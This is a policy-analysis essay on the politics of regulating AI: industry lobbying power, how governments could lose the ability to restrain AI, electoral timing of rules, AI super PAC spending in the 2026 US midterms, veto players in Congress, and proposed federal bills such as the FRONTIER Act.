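Callander drops the assumption that the power to regulate stays constant. He agrees with Gans that most learning comes from use and therefore from the growth of the industry. But a growing industry also becomes an interest group that can use its influence to stop the policymaker from intervening. Gans treated reversible and irreversible adoption as separate cases, whereas in Callander's account adoption starts out reversible and becomes less so as the industry grows. Policymakers therefore have to find the right rules before the industry is strong enough to block them.

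Callander names four sources of political power:

- **Numbers:** the votes within a company, its industry and its value chain (the suppliers and customers who depend on it).
- **Message:** how sympathetic the public is to the industry.
- **Money:** what it can spend on politics. Callander's warning example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the American elections of 2024.
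- **Coverage:** where its votes are, since electoral rules make some places matter more than others.

Political power doesn't rise in step with revenue. A developer's own staff have few votes, but its constituency grows as hospitals, farms and software companies come to rely on its models. Koonin expects this constituency to protect AI development. Data centres could spread support to more districts by bringing jobs far from the developers' headquarters, though many Democratic candidates in 2026 evidently expected to win votes by opposing them.

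The first companies to gain influence can also use it against newcomers, by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own methods. Newcomers then have a reason to copy those methods, and other approaches go unexplored. This may hurt regulators too. Gans observes that when a government discovers a harm, it needs a safer alternative to steer companies towards, but by then the industry may have gone too far with one design to switch.

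Callander's chapter has no formal model and doesn't measure how fast the power to regulate declines. An example with invented numbers shows how much that speed matters. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing harm of 100, and that acting now costs 8 and prevents the harm entirely. If the government waits, it will learn in time whether the harm is coming, but it will still be able to act only with probability r. The expected loss from waiting is then 20(1 − r) if late action costs nothing. The last column instead assumes that late action costs 30 because people and businesses have come to depend on AI.

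| Chance of still being able to act (r) | Cost of acting now | Loss from waiting, late action free | Loss from waiting, late action costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 8 | 8 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 8 | 10 | 13 |

If late action costs nothing, the government should wait at r = 0.9 but not at r = 0.5, and the two choices are equally good at r = 0.6. If late action costs 30, the government should wait only when r is above about 0.86. A legislator who says "let's wait for the evidence" is therefore making a claim about future politics as well as science.

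Under the same framework, Gans's advice to speed up adoption holds despite Callander's objection only if faster adoption speeds up learning more than it speeds up lobbying. Suppose evidence takes six years to arrive and the government's chance of being able to act falls by 5 percentage points a year, from 100% to 70%. If the industry grows twice as fast, the evidence may arrive in three years, but if the government's chance also falls twice as fast, by 10 points a year, it still ends at 70%. Faster adoption probably doesn't improve the government's position on harms that take years to appear, such as damage to children's education, because the industry's revenue arrives sooner than the evidence.

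### Which political losses can be reversed

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a demanding form of restraint, an internationally verified ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power. Many of the ways he thinks this ability could be lost are technical, such as the spread of untracked chips. Five are political, and he rates how easily each could be reversed.

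| Political pathway | What would happen | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Societal dependence and public support | The economy, the military and daily life come to rely on AI, and people like it | Difficult |
| AI company influence | Companies lobby against restraint and may use their own systems to sway opinion | Reversible |
| Refusal of international verification | Major powers will not admit inspectors to sensitive sites | Reversible |
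| Lack of deterrence and enforcement | Leaders are unwilling to punish violations | Reversible |
| Geopolitical changes | AI development spreads to more countries, or war between the US and China ends diplomacy | Difficult |

The first two rows largely overlap with Callander's four sources of power, but Barnett treats the two as separate, while Callander combines them. An election or a scandal can end a company's influence over a legislature within months, but it can't remove AI from the hospitals and banks that have reorganised their work around it. If Barnett is right, policymakers should worry less about this year's lobbying than about how many voters would be hurt by a later restriction.

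His ratings are judgements not based on data, and by "reversible" he means only that someone could undo the change. Influential companies will use their influence to keep it, so the pathway may be harder to reverse in practice than he suggests. He also expects leaders who are worried enough to restrain their own developers to be willing to punish violations by others. That may underestimate the problem Schelling described, since the punishment would still hurt the country imposing it when the time came.

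Dependence matters less if the restriction leaves existing systems alone. Barnett's proposed regime would stop the training of more powerful models but let people keep using current ones that are not catastrophically dangerous. A hospital would then lose only future improvements, and the government would face fewer angry users. Investors would still object, because they have paid for data centres expecting further progress.

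Barnett adds that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and so recommends acting early. In the illustration, this means the government doesn't know r. If it thinks r is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, the average is 0.6, and waiting is no better than acting at once, even though waiting may feel safe most of the time.

### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

Governments could also try to raise r while they wait. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid burdensome rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to make good ones later. The argument has four premises: AI could transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years; nobody knows what such systems will do or how best to govern them; a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight; and building the institutions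 for that oversight takes years, so a government that starts once the danger is obvious will be too late.

Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would produce information or expertise. Companies would report sensitive safety information to a government office, publish the rest, and later submit to audits. Employees who warned the government of serious dangers would have legal protection even if no law had been broken. Governments would pay enough to hire specialists, test models themselves, and help companies protect model weights from theft. They also favour rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, and oppose overriding state AI laws before a federal replacement exists.

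The burden on companies could be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed but never completed would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. They think governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, because even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the money. This reasoning should be applied with some restraint, since advocates of many useless programmes could claim a 5% chance of helping.

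Preparation solves only part of Callander's problem, because a government needs enough votes as well as a competent agency. Suppose it has a 60% chance of having the votes when the evidence arrives and a 50% chance of having an agency able to use them. Then r is 30%, and waiting costs 14 in the earlier illustration, with late action free. If preparation raises the chance of having a capable agency to 90%, r rises to 54% and the cost of waiting falls to 9.2, but acting now at a cost of 8 would still be better. If the chance of having the votes were 80%, the same preparation would bring the cost of waiting down to 5.6, so waiting would be better.

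Callander suggests two ways to deal with the votes. A government could give authority over AI to an agency partly protected from political pressure, or it could regulate the industry's structure so that the companies with the most money are not also the ones with the most jobs and the most popular products. It might, for example, keep the companies that train models separate from those that sell applications built on them. But large developers would resist a forced separation as strongly as they would a safety rule, so the government would need to act while it was still strong enough to win.

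Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them against political enemies. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to punish a domestic company over a contract by using powers meant for foreign adversaries. A prepared government may also regulate too eagerly. Their answer is oversight by elected politicians, which is reasonable but brings back some of the political pressure that Callander wants to keep out.

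### Early rules can be wrong and hard to remove

The strongest reason to wait, even at some political risk, is that early rules often miss their target. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the threshold would still have needed changing, which would have required another law.

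In the earlier illustration, acting now prevents the harm entirely. Suppose instead that an early rule has only a 50% chance of working and that the legislature won't return to the subject after adopting it. Acting now then costs 8 plus a remaining expected harm of 10, or 18 in total, while waiting costs only 10 even if r is as low as 0.5. With these numbers, an early rule is worth adopting only if its chance of working exceeds r by more than 40 percentage points.

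Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. This makes a commitment more credible, but it also means that mistaken rules will stay in place after the next election. Letting an agency update technical definitions reduces the damage from mistakes, though it also gives a later government an easier way to weaken the rule.

### A hostile public and a divided industry

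Callander expects the industry's growth to reduce the government's power, but message, one of his four sources of power, can also work against the industry. Barnett acknowledges that job losses or criminal misuse could offset public support for AI. The September poll on the pace of AI suggests that familiarity has not made the industry popular. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock wrote that a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. The later Senate proposal to ban superintelligence may never pass, but it shows how quickly the range of policies under debate can widen.

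If hostility raised r from 0.5 to 0.8 by the time the evidence arrived, the loss from waiting would fall from 10 to 4, and waiting would again be better than acting now. But Callander, following the political economist Mancur Olson, warns against predicting political outcomes from opinion polls. A voter who dislikes AI but chooses a candidate on other grounds gives that candidate no reason to act. Public anger also tends to peak after an accident, when a government without expertise is most likely to pass a harsh and badly designed law. Winter and Bullock argue that, because of this danger, developers too should want a competent regulator.

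The industry may also not act as one interest group. OpenAI has called for mandatory rules, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord. Callander hopes for a divided industry, because rival companies that lobby against one another would reveal what they know about the technology's dangers. He presents this as the best case, not as something he has observed. It is also in tension with his result with Li that competition makes it harder to get information out of companies. Perhaps companies will expose a rival's dangers more readily than their own. A regulator could then learn a good deal from their complaints, but would still have to check them.

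Division among companies helps a government only if they disagree about whether to have a rule at all. Developers that differ over audits or exemptions for start-ups may still unite against a law that could stop them from training their next model. A government could therefore easily pass the rules some large developers want, yet be unable to pass the restriction it had promised to impose if the evidence turned out badly.

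## Elections and the timing of restrictive measures

A government with the votes for a restrictive measure still has to decide when to adopt it and when it should take effect. An approaching election can delay these dates or bring them forward. Politicians have reason to wait if voters will notice the costs before polling day and the benefits only afterwards, and reason to hurry if voters are demanding action. Economists developed these ideas mainly to explain spending, taxes and inflation, so applying them to AI is again an analogy.

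### Why an election can delay a rule or hasten it

In *The Political Business Cycle*, Nordhaus (1975) assumed that voters judge a government by unemployment and inflation during its term but remember the latest months best. A government can bring unemployment down quickly, and the inflation this causes arrives later. It therefore wins the most votes by tolerating high unemployment just after an election and stimulating the economy just before the next one. Nordhaus compared this prediction with unemployment in nine countries from 1947 to 1972. Germany, New Zealand and the United States fitted it well, France and Sweden only slightly, and Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan hardly at all.

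By the same reasoning, governments are likely to impose burdensome AI rules early in their terms. Suppose voters' annoyance at a restriction halves every year. A restriction that reduces the government's support by eight points if it starts just before an election would reduce it by only one point if it had started three years earlier. A government can also adopt a rule before an election but have it apply afterwards, so that it gets credit for the rule before the rule burdens anyone.

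Rogoff (1990), in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, showed that budgets can follow an election cycle even if voters are rational and forget nothing, as long as they know less than the incumbent about how competent the government is. A competent incumbent can show competence by cutting taxes or raising spending that voters see at once, while reducing investments whose benefits arrive after the election. An incumbent who wanted credit for AI safety might similarly hold a signing ceremony and put off hiring the engineers who would check developers' tests. Rogoff cautioned against simply forbidding pre-election tax cuts and spending increases, because they help voters learn who governs well.

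One inequality covers both delay and haste. Let V be the value the government puts on staying in office, Δp the change in its chance of re-election if it acts before the vote, and L the policy benefit of acting then instead of afterwards. It acts before the election if

V · Δp + L > 0.

The same government could hold back a good rule and rush a bad one, as two examples with invented numbers illustrate. Suppose V is 100 and early protection is worth 2. If the rule would lower the chance of re-election by three percentage points, the sum is −3 + 2 = −1, and the government waits. Now suppose voters want action, so the rule would raise the chance by four points. Rushing it produces a worse text, however, which makes L equal to −3. The sum is 4 − 3 = 1, and the government goes ahead with the worse text.

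### Evidence from banks, mortgages and environmental budgets

*The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) examines large private banks in 21 emerging economies during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or revoke its licence before an election than after one. The difference remained when Brown and Dinç controlled for the state of the economy, each bank's finances, International Monetary Fund loans and lasting differences between countries. Closing a bank resembles withdrawing a widely used AI model because customers suffer immediately, while the losses from waiting build up unseen. But regulators can estimate the cost of an insolvent bank far better than the harm from a dangerous model.

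*Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation* (Müller 2023) examines rules that protect the financial system as a whole from excessive lending, using data on 221 elections in 58 countries between 2000 and 2014. During booms, when the case for tightening is strongest, governments were less likely to tighten limits on mortgages and consumer credit if an election was near. The pattern was stronger when the election's outcome was uncertain. The United States in 2026 also had an AI investment boom and a contested election. The comparison is limited, however, because most people who use a chatbot would never notice that its developer had to pay for an audit, whereas a family notices a refused mortgage at once.

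Term limits also let researchers compare governors who can run again with governors who cannot. List and Sturm (2006), in *How Elections Matter*, made this comparison using several decades of data on environmental spending by American states. Governors barred from running again spent less on the environment in states where environmental groups had many members, and more in states where the groups had few. The prospect of re-election had evidently led governors to spend more in the first group of states and less in the second.

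In List and Sturm's model, this happens even if most people choose a governor on other grounds, because a politician can win over the minority who care about the environment without losing many other voters. AI rules could work the same way. The studies of banks and credit support the prediction of delay, while List and Sturm's results suggest that the direction of the effect depends on what the voters who care about the issue want.

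### The AI super PACs

In 2026, people with money in AI tried to use super PACs to influence what candidates thought voters wanted and how much disagreeing with the industry would hurt them politically. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025, funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, it wants national AI standards and opposes policies that it thinks would stifle innovation or help China. Public First, which followed months later as a counterweight, supports tighter rules and opposes federal attempts to freeze state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it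 $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit but stipulated that none of the money could go to elections.

Most of the networks' advertisements avoided AI. The Los Angeles Times (2026) describes one that cited Trump's praise for a Utah Republican and another that commended an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Candidates who won with the help of such advertisements can hardly claim that voters endorsed their views on AI.

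The main exception was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, on 23 June. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Including other groups, AI super PACs spent over $27 million on the race. Micah Lasher beat Bores 39% to 35% with most votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

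Molly White, a researcher who follows the technology industry's political spending, told WUWM before the vote that the winning side would use the result to threaten other candidates. The result was a weak basis for such a threat, though, because Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and New York's governor, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, more than Leading the Future spent. Some observers thought the attacks had mainly made Bores better known. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company. A legislator watching the race could conclude that sponsoring an AI law attracts wealthy supporters as well as wealthy opponents.

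### The retreat from contested races

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Brockman had also dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

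Leading the Future gave a different reason, that it considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. This is plausible because the primary decides who goes to Congress in a district that always elects the same party.

Neither explanation fits the last weeks of the campaign. In those weeks, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). NDTV Profit reports just over $4.1 million. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

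Both networks claimed successes afterwards. Of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races undecided. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. These rates mostly reflect how safe the seats were, since Leading the Future had backed many candidates who were almost certain to win.

Most of the money behind the industry's heavy losses came from cryptocurrency groups. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million from AI and cryptocurrency groups on the losing side of nine competitive races. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on the Ohio Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won. White's figures for the individual races add up to only about $7 million of AI money, nearly $1 million of it from Public First.

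Donors also have a commitment problem, because once a candidate has won, they can only threaten to oppose him next time. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. But money may still help block a bill, which takes fewer allies than passing one.

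### AI as a voting issue

By 4 December, after a recount in Minnesota confirmed a win by 317 votes, the Democrats had 260 House seats and the Republicans had 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, depended on runoffs on 12 December that Republicans were expected to win. The Democrats also had 56 Senate seats. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* attributes the victory to discontent over the cost of living and the war against Iran, and does not mention AI.

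The main evidence that AI mattered comes from NBC's exit poll, but accounts differ on what the poll asked about. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the issue as data centres, while Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as AI and data centres together. In the poll, 56% of voters called the issue a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. If the question combined AI and data centres, the answers don't show how many voters were thinking of AI models and how many of data centre construction near their homes.

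A voter can also call several issues major without having to choose among them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit poll, but not the most important issue. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centres, yet voters there ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

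None of these polls measured how many people would change their vote over the issue, so Callander's warning about opinion polls applies. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Even so, a few voters switching could have decided a close race, as in List and Sturm's model, so AI may have mattered more in some districts than its national ranking suggests.

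### Opposition to data centres and support for rules on developers

The local ballot measures give a clearer picture of what voters want, at least on data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and took the more restrictive side on 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Some early counts differed, but all 41 results were in when National Law Review published *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The article notes that many of the limits are narrow. Several apply only to large projects, such as those using over 25 megawatts, or only for a short period, such as 180 days. In many cases, state law also protects projects that already have approval.

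These votes are a poor measure of support for rules on developers. A data centre can raise electricity bills, use scarce water and make noise, and neighbours who vote to keep it out may give up little they would miss. Almost nobody can see the benefits of a safety rule for developers, because when the rule works, no accident happens. Politicians can also satisfy opponents of data centres without restricting the training or release of any model. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permits for construction and protect households from data centres' energy costs, according to Crowell & Moring. The main bills on advanced models, from June and September, had still not become law.

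But the two concerns overlap. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and CBS News found that people who held this view tended to oppose a data centre in their community. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Still, a voter who expects harm may be worried about jobs and have no opinion on safety audits. A poll could separate these views by asking people to choose between candidates who agree on data centres and differ only on a specific rule for developers.

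Limits on data centres can also slow developers by making computing power scarcer. Texas alone accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030, according to an estimate that The Free Press Journal cites. But developers may find sites in other states.

Texas shows how an election can hasten a restrictive measure. In 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said the state would be the "epicenter" of AI development. In 2026, with an election coming and opposition growing, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found the state was still issuing some, and that officials had to shut down the automatic permit system. This order of events fits Rogoff's model, in which politicians attend first to what voters can see. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the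 pause was "in name only", promised a moratorium on construction and won. Voters may have doubted Abbott's late change of mind, but Republicans also lost the Senate race in Texas, so his defeat may have had little to do with data centres.

### Elections in a simulated AI race

Some researchers have used games to explore how elections might affect AI policy over a longer period. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies as they compete to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Every second turn, or every four years in the game, a dice roll decides the American election, with the organisers taking account of conditions such as the economy,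 unrest over unemployment and foreign interference.

The game's three senior facilitators told a specialist in drawing out expert judgements that American teams were preoccupied with elections much of the time. They recalled that when power passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new government often broke with the previous strategy, which disrupted trust and agreements and tended to end badly. The break could be worse late in the game if AI had become a major political issue. Chinese teams, which faced no elections, behaved more consistently.

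These are facilitators' impressions. Some disruption was also bound to follow, because the designers had put the elections into the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, so the games may show what players expect Republicans to do. The game has elections only every four years, with no midterms, so it cannot represent what happened in November 2026, when Congress changed hands and the president stayed.

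The facilitators also found that government teams mostly reacted to problems that AI had already caused. Some were still working on misinformation while companies were automating large numbers of jobs. This suggests that governments can act late even when elections aren't the cause.

### The dates of actual AI measures

If governments try to take credit before an election and impose burdens afterwards, the dates of their measures should show it. The table covers five binding measures and the voluntary White House accord. SB 53 is California's law on developers of advanced models, and the AI Basic Act is South Korea's general AI law.

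| Measure | Adopted | Starts to apply | Election | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | In stages after signing | US federal, 5 November 2024 | Signed 12 months before |
| EU AI Act | 13 March 2024 (Parliament's vote) | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | European Parliament, 6–9 June 2024 | Adopted 12 weeks before, applied 14 months after |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Presidential, 3 June 2025 | Adopted 5 months before, applied 7 months after |
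| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | State, 3 November 2026 | Signed 13 months before, applied 10 months before |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | State, 3 November 2026 | Signed about 11 months before, applies 2 months after |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | No date | US Congress, 3 November 2026 | Signed 5 weeks before |

The European, South Korean and New York laws were each adopted before an election and start to apply after it, as Nordhaus's reasoning would predict. The starting date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

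But an election could easily fall between a law's signature and its application by chance. The RAISE Act leaves about twelve months between the two. New York holds its main state elections every 24 months, so a twelve-month gap placed at random would include an election half the time. The EU Act's gap is about 17 months in a five-year election cycle, so the chance is 28%. South Korea's legislators could hardly have planned around the June 2025 election, because it took place only after the constitutional court removed the president that April.

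Governments also have other reasons to delay applying new rules. Developers need time to comply, and regulators need time to write guidance and hire staff. Legislative calendars affect timing too, and Californian governors decide on many bills around late September every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, five weeks before an election, and signed SB 53 on the same date in 2025, when no regular state election was due. He could not run for governor again in either case, so re-election cannot explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

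The table also leaves out measures that governments rejected or never finished, which are the ones an approaching election is most likely to have stopped. Its dates are not always final either. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). No European Parliament election was near at the time.

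A better test would begin with every serious AI bill in the American states, including those that failed. Virginia and New Jersey elect their governors in odd years, and most other states in even years. News of an AI accident would reach every state at once, but only some would be close to an election. Researchers could then compare governors who can run again with those barred by term limits, as List and Sturm did.

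Researchers would also need to compare AI bills with other bills. Suppose states pass 10% of AI bills in the year before an election and 16% at other times. If the passage rate for unrelated bills falls by the same amount, legislatures are probably just less productive before elections. If states pass 16% of unrelated bills in both periods, something about AI bills makes politicians wait.

The hundreds of state measures that Koonin counted should provide enough cases to test whether elections affect timing. But researchers would have to separate rules on developers from limits on data centres. If politicians postpone the first and hurry the second, an average across both could show no electoral effect.

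## Passing an AI law through a divided legislature

A government may want to pass a restrictive measure before the next election and still fail, because others must also agree to it. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis compared countries by their veto players, the people or bodies that must consent before policy can change. The American constitution creates three for ordinary laws: the House, the Senate and the president. In a parliamentary system, a coalition partner can become one, because the government would fall without its votes.

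A proposal can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Adding a veto player therefore never makes change easier, and it makes change harder only if the new player's views differ enough from those of the others, so two chambers that agree behave much like one.

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applies similar reasoning to the US Congress. Krehbiel places all legislators on a single line and assumes that each prefers policies closer to their own position. He then looks for the pivots, the legislators whose votes decide whether a bill reaches the required majority. Neither book deals with AI, but the analogy is fairly close because AI bills go through the same votes as other bills.

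### How far a law can go

Suppose AI policy runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest rules), and current policy is at 2. The positions below are invented.

| Who | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| President | 2 | Signs or vetoes the bill |
| Override pivot | 3 | Casts the vote that completes a two-thirds majority |
| Filibuster pivot | 4 | Casts the 60th vote in the Senate |
| Median legislator | 7 | Casts the vote that completes a simple majority |

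The president is content with current policy, which is at 2, and vetoes anything stricter, so supporters need the override pivot's vote. The override pivot prefers 3 and will not vote for a law that is further from her preference than current policy is, so the strictest law she will accept is 4. The filibuster pivot prefers 4 and would accept a law as strict as 6, but the bill needs both votes. No law stricter than 4 can pass, even though most legislators want something close to 7.

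If s is the status quo and p is the position of the least strict person whose consent the bill needs, the limit on how strict the new law can be is 2p − s. With a president at 8, who would sign any stricter law, the filibuster pivot sets the limit instead of the override pivot. The limit then rises to 2 × 4 − 2 = 6, even if no seat in Congress changes hands. An AI accident could also raise the limit to 6 under the original president if it moved the override pivot from 3 to 4.

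### Why a law that passes is likely to last

The rules that make a law hard to pass also protect it once it has passed. Suppose Congress passes a law at 6 under the strict president, and the next election brings in a president at 2 and a median legislator at 3. They want to weaken the law but again need 60 senators, so any 41 senators who prefer the current law can block the change. The pivot is now the 41st-strictest senator. If he is at 5, he will accept a cut from 6 to no lower than 4. If he is at 6 or above, he will accept no cut.

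Veto players therefore make a promise to legislate less credible and an enacted law harder to repeal. A developer has good reason to doubt a senator who promises a strict statute in 2027. But if the statute passes, the developer should expect it to remain law for several generations of models, though the administration may enforce it weakly.

This durability forces people who want strict rules to choose between passing a law now and waiting for a chance at a stricter one. If Congress sets the limit at 4 in 2027, a president who prefers 8 and takes office in 2029 cannot raise it, because 4 is exactly what the filibuster pivot wants. Without the earlier law, the limit in 2029 would have been 6. Waiting means a limit two points less strict for two years. If the chance of a strict president is 50%, waiting then gains an average of one point a year, so it is worthwhile only for someone who cares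 about what happens after 2033.

The calculation assumes that the weaker deal will still be available in 2029, which is doubtful if Callander is right about the industry's growing power. It also assumes that legislators' views stay the same, but a modest law that forced companies to report accidents might change them. Developers have the opposite incentive, because a light federal law now could protect them from a heavier one later.

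### The Congress that meets in January 2027

If the 56 Democratic senators vote together, they will need the fourth most willing Republican (the filibuster pivot) to end a filibuster and the eleventh (the override pivot) to override a veto. An override also requires 290 votes in the House if every member votes, 30 more than the Democrats have.

These numbers hold only if the Democrats vote together. According to a law-firm forecast in the National Law Review, they differ on licensing, liability and taxation, and their proposals range from technical standards to a federal charter for AI companies like the one banks hold. Supporters would need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who defects.

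Krehbiel's line of legislators also leaves out the Speaker and the committee chairs, who can in practice act as veto players because they decide which bills come to a vote. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills from a bipartisan AI package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming Democratic chairs were already lobbying against a select panel on AI, to protect their own committees' control of the subject.

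A majority can do some things without the president. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) expects the most immediate change to come through hearings, document requests and subpoenas. A Senate majority can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees to agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. A company may comply because it expects a subpoena from January, which the Democrats can issue with the votes they have. A subpoena can produce information but can't stop a company from training a model.

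### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

The most developed federal bill on advanced models is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft published in June. The Democrats leading their party's House commission on AI said that draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

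The bill covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their duties grow with their revenue and AI spending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). All of them would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Companies with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to give a licensed outside body continuing access to their records. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

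The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require new findings. The developer could challenge either order in court.

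Until January 2029, Trump's administration would decide whether to use the emergency power, because he appoints the Secretary. That may make him more willing to sign the bill. Developers who trust this administration to leave them alone would have little to fear from the power until then, though the reporting and auditing duties would still affect them.

By late November Trahan was rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say her version would widen incident reporting, leave stricter state laws in force, and add audits of work in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and she might proceed without him.

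In the pivotal-politics model, this change moves the bill towards the median House member and away from the Republicans it needs in the Senate. A Democratic House could pass it without Republican votes, but the bill would stall in the Senate or be vetoed. Trahan may still have good reasons for the change. A strong first offer leaves room for concessions, and a vetoed bill gives Democrats something to campaign on in 2028.

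### Other proposals for frontier developers

The table lists other proposals roughly from lightest to strictest, though some are hard to compare. Crowell & Moring describe most of them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Have the federal standards institute, NIST, write security standards for organisations using AI agents |
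| Anthropic's draft bill | None named | Require testing, safety plans and outside evaluation, and let a federal judge halt a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the government order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Require testing by the Energy Department before release |
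| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Khanna (Democrat) | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |

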